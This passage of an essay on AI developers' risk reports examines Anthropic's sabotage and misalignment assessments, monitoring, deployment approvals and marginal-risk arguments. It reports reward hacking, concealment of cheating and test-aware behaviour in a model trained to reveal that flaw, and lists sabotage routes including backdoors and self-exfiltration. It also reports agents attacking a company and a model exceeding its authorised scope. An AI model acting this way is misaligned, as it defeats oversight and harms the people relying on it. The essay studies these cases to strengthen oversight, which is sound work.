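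The scores of older models may also change. The post puts Mythos Preview's score at about 161, read from Anthropic's chart, whereas the figure in August was 158.91. The difference may just be an error in reading the chart, or Anthropic may have recalculated the index. Readers could tell which if the report repeated earlier models' scores beside the new ones.

### The gap between internal and public models

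Outsiders can test public models to some extent, but for a company's best internal model they usually depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Regular comparisons between that model and the company's public ones would therefore be especially valuable. Anthropic gave some of this information in August, when it described Model 2 as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5 (quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*).

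By November the gap may have been much wider. Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far ahead of their public ones, citing more than two dozen people with knowledge of the matter, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Staff at the two companies were reportedly discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use or limit them to particular purposes. The accounts are anonymous and include no published scores, and "far ahead" could mean several things. If the companies keep more of their best models internal, public releases will become a worse guide to what AI can do.

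A risk report could give the comparison in a table like the one below. The table uses Anthropic's August figures where available and describes the other entries a developer would need to fill in.

| Entry | Best released model | Best internal model | Best model in previous report, retested | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos 5 | Model 2 | Opus 4.6 | Exact version; safeguards on or off |
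| Capability index | 161.29 | 162.79 | Score on the current scale | Interval for each difference; benchmarks added or dropped |
| Research tasks (CoBench) | 50.3% | 62.8% | Score on the same tasks | Harness; attempts per task; human score of 85% |
| Independent test | Score or lower bound | Score or lower bound | Score or lower bound | Who ran it, with what access and for how long |
| Weapons-related tests | Score with and without safeguards | Score with and without safeguards | Score with and without safeguards | Elicitation methods; result that would cross the threshold |
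| First internal use | Date | Date | Date | Release date, if any |

The released model may need two columns, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform so differently on cyber tasks. The developer could also express the gap on the index as a lead in time:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Model 2's gap of 1.5 points is a lead of about 1.2 months at the older pace of 15.5 points a year, but 0.6 months at 28.8 points a year, so a company should state the pace it assumes. Greenblatt worries about a lead of more than a year. At the older pace, a one-year lead would be about 15.5 points, roughly ten times the gap Anthropic reported in August. The company should also report the lead on research tasks separately, because a specialised model like Model 2 could be much further ahead on those tasks than on the index.

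## What a report contains and how it reaches a conclusion about risk

Capability scores alone do not show how dangerous a company's models are. A developer also has to explain what harm could follow, what would prevent it and how much risk is left. Anthropic did this in much the same order for each threat in its February report:

1. It described the threat, including how the harm would come about and how bad it could be.
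2. It chose the most relevant models and gathered evidence of their abilities and behaviour.
3. It listed its safeguards and considered how well they worked.
4. It rated the residual risk.
5. It then considered the threats together and weighed them against the benefits of its work.

### From a threat to a rating

How a company describes a threat determines what evidence it needs. For sabotage, Anthropic described two hypothetical situations. In the first, models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review their work, so serious harm is very unlikely. In the second, models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, and Anthropic would consider serious harm "highly plausible", depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. Anthropic therefore needed evidence about ability, goals and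 monitoring. Opus 4.6 fell between the two situations, since it could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, but not always reliably.

Sabotage matters mainly because it could make another catastrophe more likely. If it raised the probability by 50 percent, the figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would become 3 percent. The expected harm from the sabotage would then be half the expected harm from the catastrophe without it.

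In the sabotage chapter, Anthropic assesses the model's abilities and behaviour before considering any safeguards. This helps readers see whether a low risk rating depends on the model's limits or on the safeguards. The table summarises the February findings.

| Threat | What Anthropic found | Main safeguards | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Heavy internal use of Opus 4.6, but no sign of consistent dangerous goals | Monitoring, security controls and alignment checks | Very low but not negligible |
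| Automated research | Strong on long software tasks, but far from fully automating research | Monitoring of research abilities and goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | High levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users and protection against theft | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help a well-resourced team | Monitoring of abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

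Novel weapons received the highest rating even though Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help anyone make them. The company called this threat "inherently uncertain", so the rating probably reflects how little anyone knows about it as well as how bad it could be.

Anthropic set out to assess each risk in two ways. It considered the marginal risk from its own models, which a developer can use as a reason to go ahead, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

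Anthropic's report runs to more than 100 pages, but its overall assessment of the threats and its judgment that the benefits justify the risks take up less than one. Before that, about four pages discuss the benefits, which are useful applications of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. In its summary, Anthropic calls the risk from each threat low but does not estimate the total. If four unrelated threats each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9 percent. The actual total would be harder to calculate because sabotage and automated research could each make the other threats worse.

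### Sabotage in the February report

Anthropic based its sabotage rating on four claims about Opus 4.6:

- Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- An alignment assessment found no consistent dangerous goals, and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.
- The model could not have undermined that assessment.
- The model had limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace, and limited ability to complete long software tasks.

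The alignment assessment is the main evidence, and the last two claims address the risk that a dangerous model could pass it by recognising tests or hiding its reasoning. Anthropic therefore tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out sabotage or conceal messages in ordinary text. It also drew on exercises with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it.

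Anthropic then described its safeguards, including automated checks on how staff use Claude for coding and on proposed changes to code. Finally, it assessed eight routes to catastrophe. A model might do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It might insert backdoors into code or corrupt the data that trains later models. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

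The company concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It described the limits of its safeguards in a separate passage, and said it hoped to improve its assessments as models became better at subverting them.

### Misalignment in the August report

For August, Anthropic rebuilt the argument around Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. According to thezvi, it defined risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have had their effect. It then divided misalignment into kinds and broke down the risk from each kind into three factors:

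risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of kind i exists, hᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and uᵢ is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of its likelihood or harm | Anthropic's view of its safeguards |
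|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

Three other claims support these entries. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. It considers the same eight routes to catastrophe an adequate list. It also thinks there is a low risk of engineered misalignment, meaning misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model.

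Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably catch a model planning a catastrophe at least once, because the model would have to reason about the plan many times to succeed once. Other Claude models monitor much of the internal use, and researchers examine the most worrying cases by hand. But thezvi doubts that a warning sign would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. A second round of automated checks reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

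The two reports rate slightly different threats. In February, Anthropic included cases in which a model makes "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". In August it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to thezvi, who thinks this leaves out an important danger. He cites OpenAI, whose models corrupted part of a training pipeline, without any apparent plan to cause a catastrophe, before its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If a company narrows its definition of a threat between reports, its risk rating may fall, or rise less than it should, even if its models are no safer. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by also rating the risk under the February definition.

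Anthropic still raised its rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, but said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The change therefore reflected less confidence in the whole argument, not a revised estimate for one part of it. That seems sensible, since the incidents gave reason to doubt the company's ability to notice problems. But thezvi points out that "very low" was hard to justify anyway, because Anthropic had rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one source.

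### How one wrong assumption spreads

thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. This makes the multiplication less straightforward than it appears. The factor u must describe how well safeguards would work if the misalignment existed, and a model with hidden misalignment is more likely than other models to be good at avoiding detection.

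Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it lacks them, let the chance of unknown severe misalignment be 1 percent and let safeguards miss 10 percent of the harm. If it has them, let those figures be 10 percent and 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem:

- The overall chance of misalignment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9 percent.
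- The average share of harm that safeguards miss is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18 percent.
- If misalignment does exist, however, safeguards miss about 52 percent of the harm on average, because more than half of the cases involve a model with covert capabilities.

A company that used the 18 percent figure would underestimate the risk by almost two thirds. thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, the company would already have failed to detect it, which would be a reason to expect its other safeguards to fail too.

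A developer could give two risk ratings, one based on its best guess and another that assumes its most important claim is false. Readers could then see how much the conclusion depends on that claim.

### Ratings without numbers

thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, so these labels may not be comparable from one report to the next. One reader might take "low" to mean a chance of one in a hundred, while another might take it to mean one in ten thousand. thezvi would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium.

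Summaries of the reports already disagree about what has changed. ai.rud.is describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low" in August, although Anthropic's February summary rated it "very low". Anthropic also changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering the missing classifiers, thezvi notes. The correction is welcome, but readers of the February report had relied for months on a rating that the company would not have given if it had known they were missing.

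Anthropic has reason to avoid exact probabilities. It wrote of automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Some of its evidence is also thin, such as its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 percent, which came from one interviewee. A precise probability based on such evidence could mislead readers more than a vague word would. A range would be better than either, especially if the company stated what evidence would move its estimate outside that range.

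The quantities Anthropic gives are often loose. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, but that Anthropic does not believe its AI research is moving twice as fast as a result. The company treats its threshold for automated research as a possible early warning of its main fear, a runaway acceleration equivalent to scaling up AI systems by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ in a year. That range spans seven orders of magnitude, so the size of the danger is very unclear.

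### Tests that models may recognise

A model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts that this "evaluation awareness" undermines its alignment assessments to some extent. thezvi thinks the problem is much worse if a model is dangerous, because such a model has more reason to behave differently when it detects a test.

Anthropic included a useful experiment on this in August. It trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any available means, a habit called reward hacking, and then gave it programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The model cheated often. When Anthropic presented the same tasks as a test for reward hacking, the model cheated significantly less, and often wrote in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. A version without this training behaved about the same in both cases. When told that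 someone would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide it.

The experiment shows that a good result can come from the same habit the test is supposed to detect. It does not establish that Anthropic's ordinary models behave this way, because Anthropic made this model to study a flaw. A company can partly guard against misleading results by making tests more realistic, or by checking whether a model's behaviour changes when a prompt describes the situation as a test.

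It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. A model may make this mistake more easily if it spends a larger share of its time in tests.

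### When nothing has turned up

Much of the evidence in both reports is that Anthropic looked for certain problems and did not find them. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the assessment was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that safe models always pass the assessment. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the assessment would catch 90 percent of dangerous models, but only to about 7 percent if it would catch 30 percent.

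The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to assume that the search is good. The earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By thezvi's count, models in the affected evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times. He asks whether Anthropic would notice a more serious problem if it missed this one.

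The comparison is imperfect, because the incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, while the monitoring in the report covers ordinary internal use. But Anthropic needs to show how often its monitoring would catch a serious attempt. It could plant realistic examples of misbehaviour among its records, publish the share that its monitors and staff find, and repeat the exercise for each report. Outside attacks on the monitoring, such as METR's three-week exercise, also help show how often it would catch one.

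A related weakness of the list of eight routes is that a company can prepare a defence against every threat on it and still be unprepared for one it hasn't thought of. thezvi compares this with testing a model on examples it saw in training. To learn how well its defences work in general, a company would need to test them on threats it had not planned for, and the recent incidents are a natural place to start.

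### What to report about internal use

Anthropic chose the evidence for its own reports, and laws and codes leave most of that choice to each company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard that would satisfy California and New York law and the EU code. It covers two sources of danger: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals one. For each, a developer would report on means, motive and opportunity.

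| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misbehaving model | Scores on general, research and software tests; actual contributions to research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when tempted to break rules; cases of reward hacking; studies of the model's inner workings; logs of misbehaviour | Tasks and permissions; monitoring and oversight; security tests; tests of whether controls would stop a hostile model |
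| An insider | Help the model gives beyond public models; scores on tests of dangerous abilities; resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards | Vetting of staff; records of security violations; statistics on insider risk | Number of people at each level of access; logging and monitoring; preventive controls; defences against manipulation of staff |

In this scheme, harm requires all of means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can argue that the risk is low by ruling out any one of them. In February, Anthropic argued mainly that its model lacked a motive, and also cited the model's limited means and the company's monitoring. The argument about means will weaken as models improve. A model that is good at deception may also make tests of its motives unreliable, so developers should not treat the three factors as independent.

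The row on insiders covers more than companies generally report now. Delaney and colleagues note that staff may have versions of a model without the usual safety filters, which makes misuse easier. They suggest giving this part of the report to regulators as a confidential annex, because the details could help a malicious employee. They don't focus on outside hackers because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Like Anthropic in August, they exclude harm from a model's honest errors, so a developer that followed their standard would need to cover those errors elsewhere.

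Charnock and colleagues organise their proposed disclosures by subject. Besides the facts about computing power, autonomy and human review that they would include in a description of the company, they suggest that developers answer questions such as these:

- Capabilities: Is the internal model a variant of a public one, and where is it much more capable?
- Usage: Which tasks does the company give it?
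- Safety mitigations: Has the company tried to make the model fool its monitors, and how easily can people follow the model's reasoning?
- Governance: Which uses does the company forbid, how many people have access, and what will the company do if the model behaves worryingly?

The first question is useful because outsiders who know that an internal model is a variant of a public one can make a reasonable guess about the safety training it received. They can also trace a flaw from one model to its successors. The questions about governance fill a gap in the other proposal's main table, which has no obvious place to describe how a company would respond to a warning sign.

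The two papers also differ on which models count. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, as well as released models that staff can use with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public version. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers have the same model. This broader definition seems better for studying sabotage, because a model that helps to train its successor can do damage whether or not it is public. The narrower definition is better for studying misuse by insiders, who gain little from an internal model if the public version would help them just as much.

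Charnock and colleagues concede that some answers could embarrass a company. A developer that admits letting models work for long periods with little oversight may attract criticism, and regulators could still object if the report were filed confidentially. They argue that finding such practices early still benefits the developer, which can correct them before they cause an incident. That may not persuade a company that expects to avoid an incident anyway, so companies will probably give the most revealing answers only if the law requires it.

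### Evidence for both sides or a case for safety

Even if companies agreed on what to disclose, they could use the information in different ways. A developer that has to make a safety case should not go ahead if the case fails. In a risk report, the developer can instead present the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, and might not rate the risk.

Supporters of risk reports worry that people who have to argue that a model is safe may look harder for reassuring evidence than for problems, especially if the company would go ahead even without a good argument. Experts also disagree widely about the dangers of AI, so they may learn more from the underlying facts than from one company's argument. A good risk report would describe incidents, broken commitments, staff views on future risks, and any dangers the evidence cannot rule out.

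Anthropic's August report included some unflattering facts. thezvi lists training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Its monitors read that reasoning, so a model that learns to write what graders like may become harder to monitor. Authors who had to defend the models' safety would have been more tempted to play such facts down.

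Defenders of safety cases argue that risk reports demand too little of developers. Evidence about advanced AI is often sparse, and developers control most of it. If critics must demonstrate danger, a lack of evidence is a reason to continue, and the company benefits from not looking too closely. Defenders would therefore require the company to demonstrate safety, so that a lack of evidence is a reason to stop.

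Supporters of risk reports can accept that developers should bear the burden of proof and still doubt that safety cases would enforce it. They expect companies to write poor safety cases and to face little reaction when they do. They would rather a developer include its case for safety in a wider risk report, let outsiders criticise that case, and say openly when it can no longer make one.

Anthropic's history gives some support to both arguments. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its policy required an affirmative case, though it admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced that policy with the one built around regular risk reports. A defender of safety cases could complain that Anthropic changed the rules just as they were about to matter, while a supporter of risk reports could reply that the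 old rule gave the company a reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The choice between a safety case and a report that presents the evidence on both sides depends largely on whether anyone can act if the argument for safety fails. A regulator with the power to stop a deployment should ask for a safety case, because it can refuse the deployment if the case is weak. The EU code comes close to this, since companies must justify their acceptance of a model's risks in its Model Report. If nobody outside the company can refuse, a safety case is mostly advocacy, and the evidence on both sides is more useful to readers.

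The two forms can also be combined. Delaney and colleagues call their document a risk report but want the developer to use it to argue that the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's August chapter on misalignment similarly argues for a low rating through a series of explicit claims, which made its weak points easier for critics to find. After reviewing the claims, thezvi became modestly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

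## How deployment decisions are disclosed and reviewed

Readers learn from a risk rating how dangerous a developer thinks its models are. To judge the decision to use those models anyway, they also need to know exactly which model the company approved, whether it was for internal or public use, when it was approved and by whom. They need to know what evidence the approvers had at the time, which alternatives they rejected and what conditions they set. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because, as GovAI noted in early 2026, no other frontier developer gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

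The evidence is often the hardest part for outsiders to reconstruct. In its review of the February chapter on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Readers with only the published evidence could not easily tell whether the company had good reason to go ahead.

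In February, Anthropic disclosed one alternative it had rejected, which was to extend its classifiers from known chemical and biological weapons to every use that might help someone develop a new one. It explained that a wider block could hold back useful research in the life sciences, and that it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. This explanation lets readers challenge the choice, although they would need to know how much legitimate research the wider block would stop.

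Conditions tend to be vaguer. Anthropic wrote in August about the danger that a model might hide backdoors in code, saying it "would invest the resources necessary if required". thezvi asked when this would be required and what the company would then have to do.

### Who approves a risk report

Anthropic sets out the procedure in version 3.4 of its policy:

1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
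2. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. They usually consult trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft along with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment plans.
4. They promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

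The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. But both bodies must explicitly approve the report when a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the argument that a company's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

Sending the criticism to directors is a useful safeguard because they can read the objections themselves instead of relying on the authors' account. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish those objections. The August report did include a review by Claude. According to thezvi, the review raised a worry he shares, that a company tends to manage whatever it knows it will measure. Publishing the review was interesting, but Claude is hardly an independent critic of a report about itself.

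The chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the policy does not specify what happens if he and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. GovAI suggests requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level, and expects this to be a relatively small burden on the company.

GovAI's proposal would also fix a timing problem. The board and the Trust approve reports that come out every three to six months, but Anthropic has released models a month or two apart. Suppose the company releases a model one month after a report and justifies the release by pointing to its competitors. Read literally, the policy requires the two bodies to approve the next report, which may be five months away, and customers will have been using the model for most of that time. The Responsible Scaling Officer must separately approve relevant deployment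 decisions before release, but the extra check for the most contentious justification could come too late to affect the release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Model 2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its staff had had the model for at least six weeks by then, according to the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. This means they had it by 24 February, the day Anthropic published its first periodic risk report.

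That report focused on Opus 4.6. In the chapter on novel weapons, Anthropic wrote that "our other models currently have weaker general capabilities". It may have meant only the models that the report covered, but a reader would naturally have concluded that Opus 4.6 was the company's strongest model. Staff already had access to a much stronger one or were getting it that same day.

These dates do not establish that Anthropic broke its own rules. Under the February policy, it had 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model was in scope. If it made that determination on 24 February, the analysis was due on 26 March. Publication on 7 April met the deadline only if the determination came on 8 March or later. A decision record that gave the date would show whether Anthropic met the deadline. The guide to internal-use reporting proposes a simpler rule, that a developer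 write a risk report arguing that a model is safe to deploy whenever it deploys a substantially more capable one internally.

When the analysis appeared, it was fairly frank. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but did not consider them a significant danger at this level of capability. However, it wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models", which comes close to setting a condition for the next deployment decision. Anthropic later deployed Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, both somewhat more capable. A good account of those decisions would explain how the company had corrected each of the April errors.

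By August, Anthropic had a formal review before internal deployment. As thezvi describes it, the company first allowed limited use of Model 2 in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the test evidence then came from earlier versions of the model.

thezvi is glad the review exists but wonders whether it is the wrong way round. If internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use. The difficulty is that a company learns some things about a model only by using it. A limited trial is a sensible answer, provided the company treats the move to wider use as a new decision. It should then report both dates and what it learned in between.

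### Looking back at earlier decisions

The lookback in each new report from Anthropic covers safeguards, internal deployments and roadmap goals.

The missing classifiers are the clearest test of how the review process handles safeguards. Contractors' chats had lacked them since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, The Next Web reports. The executives who approved the February report were therefore counting on a protection that those chats had never had. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating for known weapons. The original rating was wrong, but it may have been reasonable given what the executives believed. Whether they should have known better depends on whether anyone had checked that the classifiers were running on every route to the models. Establishing that is more likely to prevent a repeat than judging the rating itself.

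For internal deployments, Anthropic promises to discuss how it made each decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable in light of new information. Hindsight can distort this review by making a reckless decision look fine if nothing went wrong, or a careful one look bad after an accident. The best protection is a record of the evidence and objections, written on the day of the decision, that later reviewers can quote.

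The reviewers are also judging their own company. In 2024, Anthropic similarly checked its own compliance with the first version of its policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, and used tests in one area that were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. It concluded that every shortfall posed minimal risk, and it resolved several of them by making the rules more flexible. Some of those changes were probably improvements, but Anthropic had written the rules, judged its own breaches and then rewritten the rules. GovAI's complaint that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" also applies to the new reviews.

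Publishing the goals should make it easier to check whether any were missed. Anthropic, in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), counted two goals as met on 2 April. It had chosen and begun two ambitious security research projects, and it had written an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are real work, but neither establishes that anything is safer yet. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out, which should be more informative.

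The company may also change its goals, though it says it will try to avoid weakening them simply because it cannot meet them. Readers could hold it to this more easily if each report listed the old and new wording of any changed goal and the reason for the change.

### "Others already offer this"

A company that cannot claim its models are safe may still argue that releasing them adds little risk. If competitors already sell models that are just as dangerous, withholding its own might cost the company a great deal and protect nobody.

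Anthropic's policy has given more weight over time to what other developers do. According to GovAI, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The third made the behaviour of other developers central to the policy. Anthropic reasons that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

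In February, however, Anthropic did not need the argument because it judged the risks low both at the margin and in absolute terms, meaning they would be low even if every developer had similar models and practices.

The marginal risk argument works best for misuse, where one model can replace another. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together they create a 5 percent yearly chance that someone uses one in a catastrophic attack. If one company withdraws, the attacker uses another model and the chance remains 5 percent, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Yet the five companies together are responsible for the whole 5 percent, and the risk will persist if they all reason this way.

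The argument is much weaker for sabotage, because a model that undermines research inside one company is not a substitute for a model doing the same inside another. Suppose each of the five companies independently has a 1 percent yearly chance of such a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 4.9 percent, and it would fall to about 3.9 percent if one company stopped using its model. That company therefore adds almost 1 percentage point to the combined chance, even though its competitors pose the same risk.

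Even for misuse, the competing model has to be available to the same people, have safeguards no better than the company's own, and remain available if the company holds back. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its work may speed up other developers. They might copy its models by training on the models' outputs (distillation), learn from studying them, or benefit from the investment and computing supply that its success attracts. Suppose a new model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk directly but helps competitors enough to raise their combined risk from 4 to 4.5 percent. The total marginal risk is then 0.6 points, six times the direct figure.

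Anthropic is unsure whether speeding up the field is harmful overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also help democracies keep their lead, or mean that advanced AI arrives while hardware is still relatively scarce. The company calls these effects meaningful caveats to its low ratings. If a decision relied on marginal risk, the estimate would have to include them.

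Comparisons with competitors can also let risk ratchet upwards. If developers take turns releasing models, and each adds half a percentage point to the risk from the best model already on sale, ten releases add 5 points. OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 avoids this because that baseline is fixed.

Anthropic has promised not to rely on its competitors' behaviour in some circumstances. Two of these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated research:

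- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does.
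- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation is between the first two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. The second promise does not bind Anthropic if even one company lacks a good safety argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to do so.

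When Anthropic relies on marginal risk and has determined that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, it must also disclose how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, and the benefits of going ahead. It must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

That is a good start, but readers would need more information to test the argument. The company should name the competing models, say who can get them and give results on the same tests, with safeguards on and off. It should also estimate what would happen if it held its model back for, say, six months. For each threat, it should report the total risk beside the marginal risk, because a small increase is more serious when the danger is already large. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors,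 especially their unreleased models. In those cases, it should not resolve the uncertainty in its own favor.

Another problem is that Anthropic itself determines whether the industry-wide risk is high enough to require the extra disclosure. If it finds that the risk is "low, with substantial uncertainty", none of these requirements apply. Karnofsky described the pressure to find that models had not crossed the old thresholds. There is still pressure to find that risk is low, though it should be weaker now that a finding of high risk leads to more paperwork and two more approvals rather than a pause.

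GovAI makes the related criticism that a company will probably face a weaker reaction if it publishes a report admitting unacceptable risk and goes ahead anyway than if it breaks a promise to pause, which would draw scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. GovAI still prefers the new policy, because keeping both the promise and its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

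### Pauses and cancelled releases

Release documents record decisions to go ahead, but decisions not to proceed can be just as informative, and outsiders often learn of them late or through the press. OpenAI paused an internal deployment in 2026 and disclosed the pause only after it had ended. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

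A company may have good reasons to keep quiet during a pause, for instance if it has found a weakness that attackers could exploit. But if it discloses the pause only after it ends, nobody outside the company can question the most important decision, the one to resume, before it takes effect. The later account should at least give the dates, the reason for stopping, what the company changed, and who decided the changes were enough.

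A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally. Staff might use it to write code or train its successor, and a tendency to exceed its authority could matter more in that work than in a chat with a customer. A report on a decision not to release a model should therefore state whether internal use continues and under what restrictions.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of its exploratory models. thezvi suggests several good reasons to keep it internal. It may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up. Only some of these reasons concern risk, so readers would have learned a good deal if Anthropic had added a sentence on whether risk played a part.

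Anthropic can pause development or deployment whenever it sees fit, but its policy does not explicitly require it to tell the public that it did. In February the company said that its reports would generally review decisions to "continue or discontinue" the development and deployment of increasingly capable models. In version 3.4 of the policy, the list of past decisions to review includes only internal deployments.

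Such a duty could have drawbacks. Developers often drop experimental models for routine reasons, so a full list would bury the important cases. Disclosure could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. It might also make managers reluctant to pause if they expect headlines about a dangerous model. Or it might make them too eager to announce a pause, since calling a model "too powerful to release" is flattering publicity.

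Most of this can be handled by limiting the duty to cases where safety was a material reason for the decision and the company had either planned a release or put the model into internal use. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and a paused internal deployment would both qualify, but an abandoned experiment that nobody outside the research team had used would not. Without such entries, readers would see only approvals and could not tell whether a company's review ever leads it to hold back a model.

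## Who sees the report: redaction, confidential filing and outside review

A developer may produce several versions of a risk report. At Anthropic, some employees receive the complete text, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. What outside readers can do with a report depends on how much of it they see and what powers they have.

| Audience | What it usually receives | What it can do | Main limitation |
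|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report | Compare it with earlier reports, criticise it and put pressure on the company | Cannot check the evidence |
| A regulator | A confidential summary in California; an almost unredacted Model Report in the EU | Ask questions and, in some cases, seek penalties | The public may never learn what it read |
| An outside reviewer | The report, and sometimes internal evidence, models and staff | Test the argument and publish an opinion | Needs the company's permission for access and cannot order changes |

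Public readers have to take much of a report on trust. thezvi was sceptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The August report left him moderately more positive, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". He cannot test that assumption, but a regulator or reviewer with enough access could.

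### Why California's filings are confidential

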